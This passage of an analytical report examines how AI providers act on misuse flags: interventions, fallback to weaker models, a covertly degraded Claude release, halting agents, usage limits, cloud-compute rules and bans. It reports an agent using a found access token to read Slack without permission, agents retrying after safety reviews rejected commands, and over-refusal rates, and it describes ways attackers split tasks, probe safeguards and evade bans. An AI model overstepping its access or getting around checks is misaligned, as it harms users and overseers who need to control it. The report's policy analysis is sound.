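The cost rule seems to justify acting on any flag if the possible harm is large enough. Suppose that preventing an attack with an engineered virus does 10 million times as much good as one mistaken pause does harm. The rule then justifies a pause whenever the probability of an attack is above 1 in 10 million. Even the monitor with a precision of 0.2% seems to clear that threshold easily.

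But this uses the base rate for all misuse, 1 in 10,000, at which the provider would have to pause every conversation, including those without a flag. Attempts at a catastrophic attack must be far rarer, so the monitor's accuracy still matters, even with so much at stake. If there is one attempt in a billion conversations, a flag from the monitor with a 5% false positive rate raises the probability to about 1 in 54 million, which is too low even for a pause. A flag from the monitor with a 0.05% rate raises it to about 1 in 540,000, which is high enough for a pause.

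The argument works best for mild, automatic actions. Even on weak evidence, a provider can reasonably withhold one answer about how to grow a dangerous virus, because doing so may delay a legitimate scientist but could deny an attacker a step they can't work out alone.

Severe actions are much harder to defend on the same evidence because they would affect so many people. In a billion conversations, the monitor with the 5% rate would wrongly flag about 50 million and catch, at best, the one attempt. If the provider closed an account after every flag, many of the people it shut out would be biologists, including some who develop vaccines and treatments. Banning them could leave society less prepared for the attack the bans were meant to prevent.

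H also includes only the harm that an action would prevent. If the provider has withheld the crucial answer, a ban may prevent little further harm. If the user already has the answer, closing the account may come too late. If a ban would reduce the chance of the attack by only 1 in 10,000, H falls from 10 million to 1,000. If a wrongful ban costs 1,000, as in the earlier table, the provider then needs a probability of 50% before banning anyone.

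Monitors often give their first warning too early, when it may interrupt work that is still harmless, or too late to prevent the harm. Pramod and colleagues tested 17 versions of monitors on AI agents and gave credit only if the first flag came between the agent's first harmful step and the moment it achieved the harmful goal. Some monitors were very good overall at telling harmful conversations from harmless ones, but when a user had divided a harmful task into innocent-looking requests, all of them were poor at flagging it within that period.

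Acting on every flag can make dangerous cases harder to find. If a review takes five minutes, the 50,000 flags in the original example would take about 4,200 hours, or a week's work for more than 100 people. The 593 flags from the monitor with the 0.05% rate would take about 50 hours. A team with time for 600 reviews could check all 593 and find all 93 real cases, but it would expect to find only one if it chose 600 flags at random from the 50,000.

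The team could review the highest scores first, but then nobody would look at most of the weak flags. O'Brien and colleagues also warn of "alert fatigue", in which staff see so many false alarms that they stop treating alerts as emergencies. They might then only glance at the one flag that pointed to a catastrophic attack.

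## Stopping a response or switching to a weaker model

The mildest enforcement measures affect one interaction and leave the user's account open, so a provider can use them on much weaker evidence than a ban requires.

Shah and colleagues distinguish hard interventions, which block an answer or replace it with a canned reply, from soft ones, which add an instruction for the model or rewrite its output. A hard intervention reliably withholds the answer, but a wrongly flagged user gets no help, and an attacker learns that a monitor has reacted. With a soft intervention, a wrongly flagged user may still get a useful answer, but the provider has to trust a model to leave out the harmful part.

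| Action | What the user sees | Harm already done | Cost to a legitimate user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added instruction | An ordinary answer, perhaps a vaguer one | None from this request | A less useful answer with no explanation |
| Rewritten output | An ordinary answer after a short wait | None, if the provider holds back the original | Missing or altered details |
| Fallback | An answer from a weaker model, usually with a notice | None from this request | A worse answer |
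| Refusal | A short message | None from this request | No answer |
| Response cut off midway | Part of an answer | Whatever the user has already read | An unfinished answer |
| Closed conversation | A notice, and no way to continue | Anything harmful in earlier answers | Loss of the conversation's context |
| Halted agent task | A warning or an error | Every harmful action the agent has completed | Half-finished work to check and repair |

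### Changing the answer

Suppose a monitor suspects that a user who wants a recruitment letter is running a fake job scam. The provider can add an instruction telling the model to leave out any request for money or identity documents. A real recruiter can still use the letter, but it lacks the requests the scam depends on.

The provider could instead let the model finish the letter and have a second model remove any request for payment. This can catch harm that wasn't apparent from the user's prompt, but the provider has to hold the letter back until the second model has finished.

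Both measures work best when the harmful part is easy to separate from the rest. For example, a recruitment letter is still usable without a request for money, but an exploit (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) is useless to everyone once it no longer works. Rewriting a technical answer can also introduce mistakes that the user may have no reason to look for.

### Fallback and refusal

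Falling back to a weaker model lies between hard and soft interventions, because it blocks one model's answer but gives the user another's. This limits misuse to what the weaker model can do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Fable 5 performs about as well on cybersecurity tests as the older Claude Opus 4.8, because its classifiers route those tasks to Opus 4.8.

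Switching to a weaker model therefore makes most sense when only the newest model's abilities are dangerous. It would do little to stop the fake job offer, since a much weaker model can write a convincing letter.

Refusals prevent more misuse, but they also hinder legitimate users more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. SecureBio counted answers without real substance as refusals, which is reasonable because legitimate users can't do much with them either.

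Legitimate users lose more help in cybersecurity. Defenders often write a small exploit to confirm that a flaw is real before they spend time fixing it. Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks with its standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access programme for approved defenders. The standard safeguards therefore withhold nearly all of this help from everyone outside the programme, whatever their purpose.

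### Stopping partway through

When a monitor flags an answer that the model is still writing, the provider can cut it off. OpenAI's misuse monitoring for Astra sometimes pauses the answer first. If an activation probe detects signs that harmful text may be coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a second check runs. If the check confirms the harm, the system blocks the rest of the answer. Otherwise the answer continues, so a false alarm causes only a short delay.

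Pausing or cutting off a response doesn't undo the user's access to the text already displayed. This matters much more if the answer began with the crucial step than if it began with general background. The provider can avoid the problem by checking every passage before displaying it, but this slows answers for everyone.

Closing the whole conversation goes further, because the user can't keep rewording a request in a discussion that has gradually led the model towards giving harmful help. But if the account stays open, the user can start another conversation. A legitimate user can do the same, but may have to upload documents and explain a long project again.

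### Halting an agent

An agent edits files, runs commands and sends messages, so its work can have effects long before it gives a final answer. If a provider halts a scammer's agent after it has sent 200 of 500 messages, the other 300 won't be sent, but the provider can't recall the first 200.

Halting a legitimate task can cause harm. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer records to a new database. It copies them in batches, deletes each batch from the old database, and switches the company's app to the new one at the end. If a monitor halts it after 6,000 records, the app is still reading the old database, which no longer contains those records. They are safe in the new database, but someone has to notice the problem and finish the move or undo it.

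The harm from a mistaken halt therefore depends on when it happens. Before the agent's first deletion, a halt does little more harm than a refusal. Halfway through the deletions, the provider should require stronger evidence before halting the agent, unless the agent's next action would do more damage than the halt.

OpenAI does stop agent tasks automatically when Astra is using tools, but the system that does so looks mainly for misbehaviour by the model. Astra has two separate kinds of monitoring:

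- **Misuse monitoring** looks for prohibited help with biological, chemical or cyber threats, and blocks the response.
- **Misalignment monitoring** reads the agent's written reasoning and its actions, looking for signs that it is exceeding the user's instructions. It can pause or end the conversation.

In one of OpenAI's simulations, Astra behaved in the sort of way the second system is meant to catch. A user asked Astra to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications. Astra found the service's secret access token and, without asking permission, used it to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The user had done nothing wrong. In 54,218 simulated coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses for behaviour it rated at least this serious, or about one per 1,600 tasks.

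An agent may be following its instructions perfectly when it is misused. In the earlier example, the agent that overwrote the billing system's ledger did exactly what the user asked, so a monitor that checks only for disobedience would not have stopped it. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, warns against treating a flag as proof that the user broke a rule, or even that the agent disobeyed. A provider that counted these flags as evidence towards a ban could punish users for the model's mistakes.

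What happens after a halt depends on how the person is using Astra. According to OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, some users can read an explanation, compare the agent's actions with what they wanted, and let the task continue. The monitor stays on and may pause the task again. On mobile, or when a customer has arranged for OpenAI not to retain its data, the chat may end without a detailed explanation or a way to resume it. API developers receive an error and can't resume the conversation.

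The monitor works alongside the agent and doesn't approve each action in advance, so a harmful action may be complete before the agent is stopped. An alert that OpenAI has registered a block doesn't confirm that the agent has stopped. OpenAI tells developers to have their own software stop carrying out the agent's actions, to keep the records, and to ask a person to review any changes already made. It also tells them not to retry the task automatically.

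A provider also has to recognise that several requests belong to the same task. Some API requests carry nothing that links them to a continuing conversation. OpenAI can still check these and send the developer an alert, but it can't halt the task automatically.

When an action is hard to reverse, it is safer to check it before the agent acts. OpenAI's Codex has an Auto-review feature that uses a second model to review certain commands before they run. If a command is blocked, the agent receives an instruction not to try anything similar. It can then look for a safer method, so one blocked command doesn't have to end the task.

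However, agents sometimes try to get around a rejection. In a test that began just after Auto-review had rejected a command, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 5% of the time, mostly by retrying something similar. OpenAI saw no such attempts by Astra. Checking every step would slow agents down, but a provider could check only actions that delete data, send messages or make payments.

### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic used fallback on a large scale when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was the most capable model it had offered to the public. It had the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use, but added classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. When a classifier flagged a request, Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice.

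Anthropic's own apps worked this way. Developers who used the main API received a refusal with a reason, unless they had switched on fallback. The same flag could therefore lead to a slightly worse answer for one person and no answer for another.

Anthropic said at launch that it had set the classifiers to be cautious and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. They triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. In biology and chemistry, Fable 5 switched to a weaker model for most requests, whatever their purpose. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons, but was no longer certain that this was enough.

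One reason was a test in which models predicted how genetic changes to a virus used to deliver gene therapies would affect the assembly of its outer shell. Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic hadn't trained them for the task. The same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

Anthropic kept the older classifiers that block help with biological and chemical weapons outright, and used fallback for the much wider range of related requests. This division is sensible because a mistaken fallback does less harm than a mistaken refusal. A biology student with an ordinary question still got an answer from Anthropic's next most capable model, but a researcher who needed Fable 5's new abilities lost access to them.

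Users soon posted examples of cyber and biology requests that had triggered the filters. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that the filters seemed quite sensitive. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, called them "a little too trigger-happy".

As the 5% figure shows, a cautious setting can affect many harmless sessions. If fallback occurred in 5% of sessions and one session in 10,000 involved misuse, at most one fallback in 500 would have stopped misuse. The policy would then be worthwhile only if the good from stopping one case of misuse were at least 500 times the harm from one mistaken fallback. That is plausible for a serious cyberattack or an engineered virus, but much less so for minor misuse.

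Anthropic promised to make the classifiers more precise after launch. It designed the safeguards for the later Fable 5.1 to block the same potentially risky exchanges but allow some searches for software vulnerabilities.

### The hidden safeguard

The first version of the system card also described a safeguard for requests for help with developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing specialised chips. Fable 5 still answered these requests, but Anthropic deliberately made the answers less effective, without switching to another model or telling the user.

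The card listed three possible soft interventions. Anthropic could change the prompt or use steering vectors, which push the model's internal activations in a chosen direction. It could also use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes a model's behaviour by training only a small number of parameters.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Some commentators reported this as 0.03% of developers, but a share of traffic doesn't show how many people are affected.

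Anthropic mainly argued that Fable 5 could help other companies build equally dangerous systems without adequate safeguards. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and it didn't want to help those most willing to break them. It later told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, that its safeguards would also protect national security by stopping foreign adversaries from using Claude to optimise their chips.

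This is an unusual case of misuse, if it is misuse at all. Someone who trains a language model may intend no harm, and the danger Anthropic described came mainly from speeding up AI development in general.

The reaction was immediate and hostile, and came from AI safety experts as well as Anthropic's usual critics. On 10 June, the day after the release, Anthropic apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". It kept the restriction, but announced that flagged requests would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8 and that API users would receive a reason for each refusal. It published a revised system card on 11 June.

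### Should a provider tell the user?

Anthropic had a serious reason for hiding the measure. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An attacker can learn from each response whether a particular wording triggers the fallback. To withstand this probing, a classifier may need to cover a wide margin around the forbidden subject, which catches more legitimate requests. Anthropic said that an invisible safeguard could be narrower and have very few false positives. When it made the measure visible, it warned users to expect more false positives.

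Anderljung and Hazell similarly argued in 2023 that some interventions work best when few people know their details, or even that they exist, because misusers who know a precise rule can stay just inside it. But they were discussing measures that hardly affect legitimate use, such as making outputs traceable. A hidden safeguard that weakens answers can do real damage to legitimate users, who don't know to look for help elsewhere.

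Critics mainly objected that users could no longer assume a bad answer was an honest mistake. Ready (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, gave the example of his small travel company, which trains models to search and rank results. If Claude gave him poor advice about one of these models, he couldn't tell whether Claude had made a mistake, the problem was unsolvable, or a hidden policy had taken effect. He added that ordinary companies now use many techniques that only AI laboratories once used, so it isn't clear who counts as a frontier developer.

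A rare measure can cause this doubt much more often than it takes effect. If ordinary mistakes spoiled 5% of Claude's answers and the hidden measure weakened another 0.03%, only about one bad answer in 170 would be deliberate, but the user couldn't tell which. The share of bad answers that are deliberate could be much higher for someone who works on training systems all day.

Other critics objected to the restriction as well as the secrecy. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast.ai, argued that Anthropic was hindering everyone else's frontier research while still using its best model for its own. In his view, the frontier would keep advancing and Anthropic would gain more power over it. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought this "secret sabotage", as he called it, strengthened the claim that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Making the fallback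 visible doesn't answer Howard's objection. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

The critics have the better argument about secrecy. A provider can keep the details of a classifier secret and still tell users each time it has changed or withheld an answer. Telling them gives attackers some information, but it also lets legitimate users switch to another tool or report a false positive. If users aren't told, outsiders can't check a claim that false positives are very rare.

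Hiding the measure may not have offered much protection from rival AI companies. They test their training code before relying on it, so they might have noticed that Claude's help was poor. Anthropic had also disclosed the measure in the 319-page system card, which could have alerted rivals but which many ordinary developers would never read.

Secrecy might work better where users can't easily test an answer, as with a laboratory procedure that takes weeks. But a wrongly flagged scientist could waste those weeks, or have an accident, by following instructions that the provider deliberately made worse.

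## Limiting how much a user or customer can run

After a provider blocks one answer, the user can still send thousands more requests, and some may get past the monitor. The provider can also limit how much each user runs. This restricts misuse that depends on volume, even when the provider can't tell which requests are harmful.

Most limits apply to every customer, whether or not the provider suspects misuse. Providers use them to share out scarce processors and to prevent one customer's faulty software from overloading the service. They often raise a customer's limits as the customer spends more. A provider can also impose a much lower limit on one account after a monitor flags it.

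A general limit slows even misuse that nobody has noticed, but it also restricts every heavy user. Imposing a limit only after a flag leaves most heavy users alone, but it doesn't slow misuse that the monitor misses.

### What a provider can cap

| What the provider caps | What this restricts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per minute | Sudden bursts from automated software | The daily total can still be very large |
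| Tokens per day | The total amount of text | People who work with long documents reach the limit quickly |
| Agents running at once | Work on many targets in parallel | One agent may be enough to do serious harm |
| Context length (how much text the model can consider at once) | Long tasks and large software projects | It makes the model worse for everyone with a long task |
| Rented processors | Training models or running them on a large scale | A small model needs very few |

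A provider can limit requests by giving each account an allowance that refills at a steady rate. Suppose an account can save up 60 requests and gains one more every second. Its owner can send 60 at once and then one per second. Software that goes faster receives an error message and has to wait. The account can still send more than 86,000 requests in a day, so a provider that wants to restrict a spam campaign also needs a daily limit.

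O'Brien and colleagues also list limits on how many people can use a model and how many applications developers can build on it. These would slow the spread of a new model but do little to stop one determined user. The model's developer also has a harder time identifying people who use the model through another company's application.

### Restoring an old limit

A general limit can help when a provider knows that misuse is happening but not who is responsible. In the scenario by O'Brien and colleagues about the campaign against a small country, the company's hourly limit at first forces AI agents to stop several minutes into each hour. When the company raises the limit, agents become practical and start-ups sell them to ordinary customers. Journalists then uncover the campaign. A separate network of agents is also found to be stealing trade secrets about US computer chips, and nobody knows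 who is directing it.

When the company restores the old limit, it exempts approved customers, including emergency services and energy companies. It contacts other safety-critical customers to discuss switching to different systems.

The exemption works only if the company has drawn up its list before the emergency. It also makes approved accounts more attractive to attackers. In another of the paper's scenarios, a company decides against keeping access open for approved customers because attackers could break into their accounts.

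Meanwhile, the start-ups lose a working product for months because of what other people did. Some would move to a competitor, which gives the company a strong reason to lift the limit too early.

### How limits and bans multiply

Suppose an influence operation needs a million messages, and each of its accounts has a 5% chance per day of being caught and banned. An account then lasts 20 days on average. With a limit of 10,000 messages a day, the average account sends 200,000 before the ban, so the operation needs about five accounts. With a limit of 1,000 a day, it needs about fifty.

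accounts lost = N × p / L

Here N is the number of messages needed, p is the daily chance of being caught and L is the daily limit.

| Daily limit | Daily chance of being caught | Messages per account | Accounts lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5% | 200,000 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 100,000 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 20,000 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 10,000 | 100 |

If the provider cuts the limit to a tenth and doubles the chance of catching an account, the operation loses 20 times as many accounts. Each measure is much weaker without the other. If an account could send 100,000 messages a day, it would finish the job in ten days and have a 60% chance of never being caught. If the provider had a strict limit but never banned anyone, the operator could open more accounts and keep them all.

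The text itself costs very little. In 2023, Anderljung and Hazell put the price of an OpenAI model at $0.002 per 750 words. At that price, a million 100-word messages would cost about $267. If each replacement account cost $20, the stricter limit would raise the cost of replacements from $100 to $1,000, which might deter a spammer but not a government.

### If sending less makes an account harder to catch

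The calculation assumes that an account's chance of being caught doesn't depend on how much it sends. That is plausible if the provider finds accounts through a shared payment card or device, but less plausible if it finds them through their messages.

Suppose instead that every message has the same chance of exposing the account, about 1 in 200,000. The average account then sends 200,000 messages before it is banned, whatever the limit, so an operation sending a million messages loses about five accounts in either case. The stricter limit would still slow an operator using one account at a time, who would need 1,000 days instead of 100 to send them all. An operator using ten accounts at once could make up the difference.

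A stricter limit can even make misuse harder to detect. Suppose the provider reviews any account with at least five flags in a month, and an account sending 10,000 messages a day gets ten flags a month on average. If the flags occur at random, about 97% of such accounts will be reviewed each month. If the provider limits accounts to 1,000 messages a day, the average falls to one flag a month, and only about 0.4% of accounts reach five. An operation that used ten of these accounts for 100 days would probably lose none of them. A provider that tightens its limits should also lower its threshold for review, or add up the flags from linked accounts.

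### Where volume matters

Usage limits work best when each request adds a little to the harm, as in spam, mass fraud and influence campaigns. Anderljung and Hazell include them among the measures against large-scale abuse of image generators. Limits do less against a fraudster who spends weeks talking to a few wealthy victims.

Copying a model through its outputs also takes many requests. The campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day from about 3,500 accounts. With a daily limit of 100 requests per account, it would have needed about 30,000 accounts. US lawmakers have proposed federal guidance on countering such copying, according to Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*.

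A limit does almost nothing to prevent a single dangerous answer, because someone who wants a crucial step in growing a virus may need only one request. It can slow the search for a way past the monitor, but it hardly matters once someone has found one. Testers of Anthropic's probe-based system found one serious vulnerability in about 196,000 attempts. At 100 attempts a day, one account would need more than five years to make that many. This estimate is very rough because it rests on a single discovery, and a group could finish sooner by sharing the work.

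A provider could limit only the number of blocked requests, which would restrict this kind of probing without affecting most users. Security professionals would still reach the limit more often than others.

### The cost to heavy users

High volume is weak evidence of misuse. Suppose 10,000 legitimate accounts and 100 accounts used for mass misuse all send more than 1,000 requests a day. Limiting every account to 1,000 would restrict 100 legitimate accounts for each one used for misuse. A researcher who wanted a model to classify 50,000 historical documents, one per request, would have to wait 50 days.

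Providers can give established customers higher limits, and often do for commercial reasons. But this favours large companies over students, new businesses and independent researchers, who may have equally good reasons for heavy use but no record with the provider.

A limit imposed after a flag can have very little effect on an ordinary user. Someone who sends 40 requests a day wouldn't notice a limit of 200, while an account sending 10,000 spam messages a day would lose 98% of its output. The invented scale used earlier puts the harm to a wrongly flagged user at 1 for a brief pause and 1,000 for a ban. Suppose a week of throttling does 10 units of harm if the flag is wrong and prevents 100 if it is right. Throttling is then justified when the probability of misuse is above about 9%, so a flag from the monitor with 16% precision would be enough.

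The required probability of misuse is much higher if the flagged account belongs to a business whose product stops working after 200 requests. If throttling that business costs 500, the provider needs a probability of 83%. It should therefore check an account's normal use before choosing a limit, and get much stronger evidence before throttling a product that many people depend on.

Throttling also gives investigators time to look for linked accounts while the suspect is active. But a scammer limited to 200 messages a day can still send 1,400 in a week. Once the evidence is strong enough for a ban, waiting puts more people at risk.

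### Companies that rent out computing power

A model developer's limits don't affect someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on rented processors. The cloud company that owns the processors can still act because it controls the customer's access to them.

This control does little against misuse that needs only a small model. Suppose one processor can generate 2,000 tokens a second by working on many messages at once. A million 100-word messages contain roughly 130 million tokens, so it could write them all in about 18 hours. To the cloud company, this would look like any other small rental. The control is much more effective when a customer needs hundreds or thousands of processors, for example to train a large model or run a very large number of agents.

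A cloud company can see which processors a customer rents, how long they run, how they are connected and how much data goes in and out, without reading the data itself. It also has billing records. Thousands of closely connected processors running at full capacity for weeks suggest that the customer is training a large model. If use rises every morning and falls at night, the customer is more likely to be running a service for the public.

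The company can't tell from these patterns what a model is for, because one meant to find security flaws for criminals could produce much the same pattern as one meant to find them for defenders. It can learn more when it also hosts the model and checks prompts and answers, as Microsoft does for the OpenAI models it sells through Azure, but that involves examining the customer's data.

Cloud companies can use know-your-customer checks to find out who is renting their processors. Banks use similar checks to confirm a customer's identity and find out who owns a company. Anderljung and Hazell wrote in 2023 that many cloud companies and chip sellers probably already screened customers against the Entity List, a US government list of organisations subject to special export restrictions. They suggested extending the checks to others likely to misuse computing power.

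They also thought that customers might need to give more assurances the more computing power they use. This makes sense, because detailed checks on every student who rents one processor for an afternoon would be expensive and would prevent little misuse. But even a thorough check mainly establishes who the customer is. It may not reveal what an unknown company intends to do, or who is buying access from a reseller.

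### Cutting off or slowing a cloud customer

A cloud company can easily disconnect a customer by cancelling its access credentials and stopping its machines, but deciding that this is justified is harder. The company needs a contract that allows disconnection, evidence that connects the misuse to the right customer, and a plan for people who rely on that customer's service. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that model developers make sure, before an emergency, that the companies supplying their computing power have suitable tools and procedures.

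The cloud company could slow a customer by reducing the number of processors it provides. A job that takes 30 days on 1,000 processors would take at least 300 days on 100. But a large training run may stop when it loses processors, until the customer restarts it from a saved copy with a new configuration. A customer's chatbot might keep running, but all its users would wait longer.

No well-known public case shows a cloud company slowing a customer's computing because of AI misuse. Companies might have little reason to publicise one, so this doesn't prove that it never happens. In a prominent case in September 2025, however, Microsoft disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after The Guardian reported that the unit was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls.

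Microsoft said it had examined its own business records, not the customer's content. It found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. The case shows that a cloud company can act without reading a customer's files, but the investigation began because of journalists' reporting, not because of an unusual pattern in Microsoft's records.

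### Rules for cloud companies

The main US rule on renting out advanced processors depends on where a customer is based, not on whether it has misused AI. For years, export controls didn't cover such rentals. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency in charge of export controls, took this position in 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014. A foreign company that couldn't buy a restricted chip could therefore rent time on one in another country.

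A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on chip exports (BIS, 2026). Suppliers need a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain customers. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

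According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means a total processing performance of more than 12 million. A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 H100s would reach the threshold.

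The threshold works much like a volume limit on the combined use of a whole group of customers, and an operator can't avoid it by dividing the work among linked data centres. The rule also covers chips that a data centre bought for a permitted purpose and later uses for these customers. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so details may change.

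To comply, data centres need to know who ultimately owns their customers. But the rule doesn't require them to look for fraud or cyberattacks, and a criminal group based in a permitted country could rent as much as before.

A broader proposal from January 2024 came closer to dealing with misuse. According to the law firm Blank Rome, it would have required US cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify foreign customers' identities and report those who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. It would also have let the Commerce Department restrict or prohibit access for particular foreign customers or for people in certain countries.

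The proposal drew on two executive orders, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*. President Trump revoked one of them, the order on AI safety, in January 2025. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the proposal as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025.

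Some narrower requirements exist. Under a January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026), applicants for certain chip export licences must show that the recipient will screen customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. They must also list remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran.

Congress has considered other approaches. The Cloud Security Act, introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department (IANS, 2026, *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole*). One of its sponsors said it would give companies the legal clarity to do so. A House bill introduced in July addresses dangerous AI systems rather than suspicious customers. It would require developers to be able to shut their systems down and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown (PYMNTS, 2026, *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle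 Rogue AI Systems*). The government could also restrict a risky model without shutting it down (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*).

Since 2022, India has required cloud companies to record each customer's validated name and address, who owns the customer and why it is hiring the service, and to keep this information for at least five years. The EU's AI Act mainly regulates companies that develop, supply or use AI systems, and doesn't require a company that only rents out processors to screen its customers for possible AI misuse.

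The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026) reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, planned to renew his call on 8 December for a US law requiring cloud providers to screen customers who develop AI on rented infrastructure and report suspicious behaviour. He was still asking for this, which suggests that the United States has no such general requirement. If every US provider had to do this, a customer rejected by Microsoft couldn't simply move to a US competitor with weaker checks.

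## Blocking users and keeping them out

A throttled user can still use the model, only more slowly. Once a provider is confident that someone is misusing the model, it can block them completely, although it often tries milder steps first.

Anthropic says it warns users when it believes their prompts break its usage policy. For API customers, it bases warnings on how much rule-breaking there is across the customer's whole account. It may also put an organisation on hold because of unusual activity, even if some members' own accounts are in good standing. It bans accounts for repeated violations, for other breaches of its terms, and for signing up from a country where it doesn't offer Claude. Banned users can still log in to delete their accounts and, depending on what they did, export some or all of their data.

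Microsoft's healthcare agent service, which organisations use to build medical chatbots, blocks any prompt that its filters classify as hateful, sexual, violent, related to self-harm or an attempted jailbreak. If a user sends several such prompts in a short time, the service automatically cuts that user off from AI-generated answers. Microsoft's documentation doesn't specify the number of prompts or the length of the period. If the user hasn't signed in, the service can block only the conversation, and the person may be able to start another. Some of the people blocked may be patients describing their own injuries, so it helps that the organisation running the chatbot can see each block and lift it.

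### What a block attaches to

| What the provider blocks | What this stops | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Account | All use under one login | The user may only need a new email address |
| Payment card | Other paid accounts using the same card | The card may be stolen or disposable |
| Device or network address | New accounts from the same machine or connection | Other people may share it |
| API key | All software that uses the key | The rightful owner loses service if someone stole the key |
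| Organisation | Everyone who works there | Most of them may have done nothing wrong |
| Region | Everyone who appears to connect from there | It shuts out ordinary residents and misses people who hide their location |
| Verified person | Every account that needs the same identity document | The person may use someone else's identity |

Blocking is especially awkward when an API key has been stolen, because revoking the key stops the thief but also stops the victim's own software until the victim installs a new one. According to Anthropic, criminals linked to the data-theft group ShinyHunters used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

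A regional rule is much easier to apply because the provider doesn't have to prove misuse. In two cases from 2026, researchers used Claude for work on venoms and toxins that could have led to either medicines or weapons. Anthropic's biology classifier let most of this work through because Anthropic had designed it to keep novices from making known weapons. The company banned the researchers for using Claude in unsupported countries and doesn't claim they intended harm.

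### Why banned users come back

The best-documented case of a banned user returning involves the platform that served dozens of life-science researchers. Anthropic found it after its classifier blocked the chikungunya grant application. In May 2026 Anthropic banned all the accounts it had connected to the platform, worked with partners to take down the networks that disguised its location, and told governments and other affected AI companies. The operator returned within days, and within weeks it was developing the platform from consumer subscriptions registered to new identities. The researchers kept reaching Claude through partner services with zero-data-retention arrangements, so nobody stored the conversations for later review.

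Some banned users return simply by opening a second account. The attacker in the 2026 Tumbler Ridge school shooting in Canada had done this after OpenAI banned the first one.

Resellers make it even easier for blocked users to return because they keep accounts in reserve. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes one network that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and replaced each one that Anthropic banned.

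A reseller's customers may not know which model they are using. Anthropic found that Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, had secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's. It used a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts. If it spread the requests evenly, each account sent fewer than six a day, so the usage limits described earlier would hardly have slowed Moonshot. Banning an account also would not have identified the people who wrote the prompts.

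Other users switch to a different provider or already use several. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that a banned influence operation, probably from Russia, had returned to ChatGPT to write prompts for what appeared to be other companies' video models. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, tried to copy Claude Fable's cyber abilities but gave up when Anthropic's safeguards weakened the results. Its staff then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and a leading model from another US company because they thought both had weaker safeguards.

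Some users also run their own models. One researcher in China used Claude to build software for planning attacks on air defences, and ran a self-hosted model alongside Claude. Anthropic could ban the researcher's accounts but couldn't shut down the self-hosted model.

### Identity checks, linked accounts and shared warnings

A provider can make it harder for blocked users to return by asking for something more difficult to replace than an email address. When Anthropic sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, it can require users to prove who they are, and it bans accounts that fail. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that users need a physical, government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the images.

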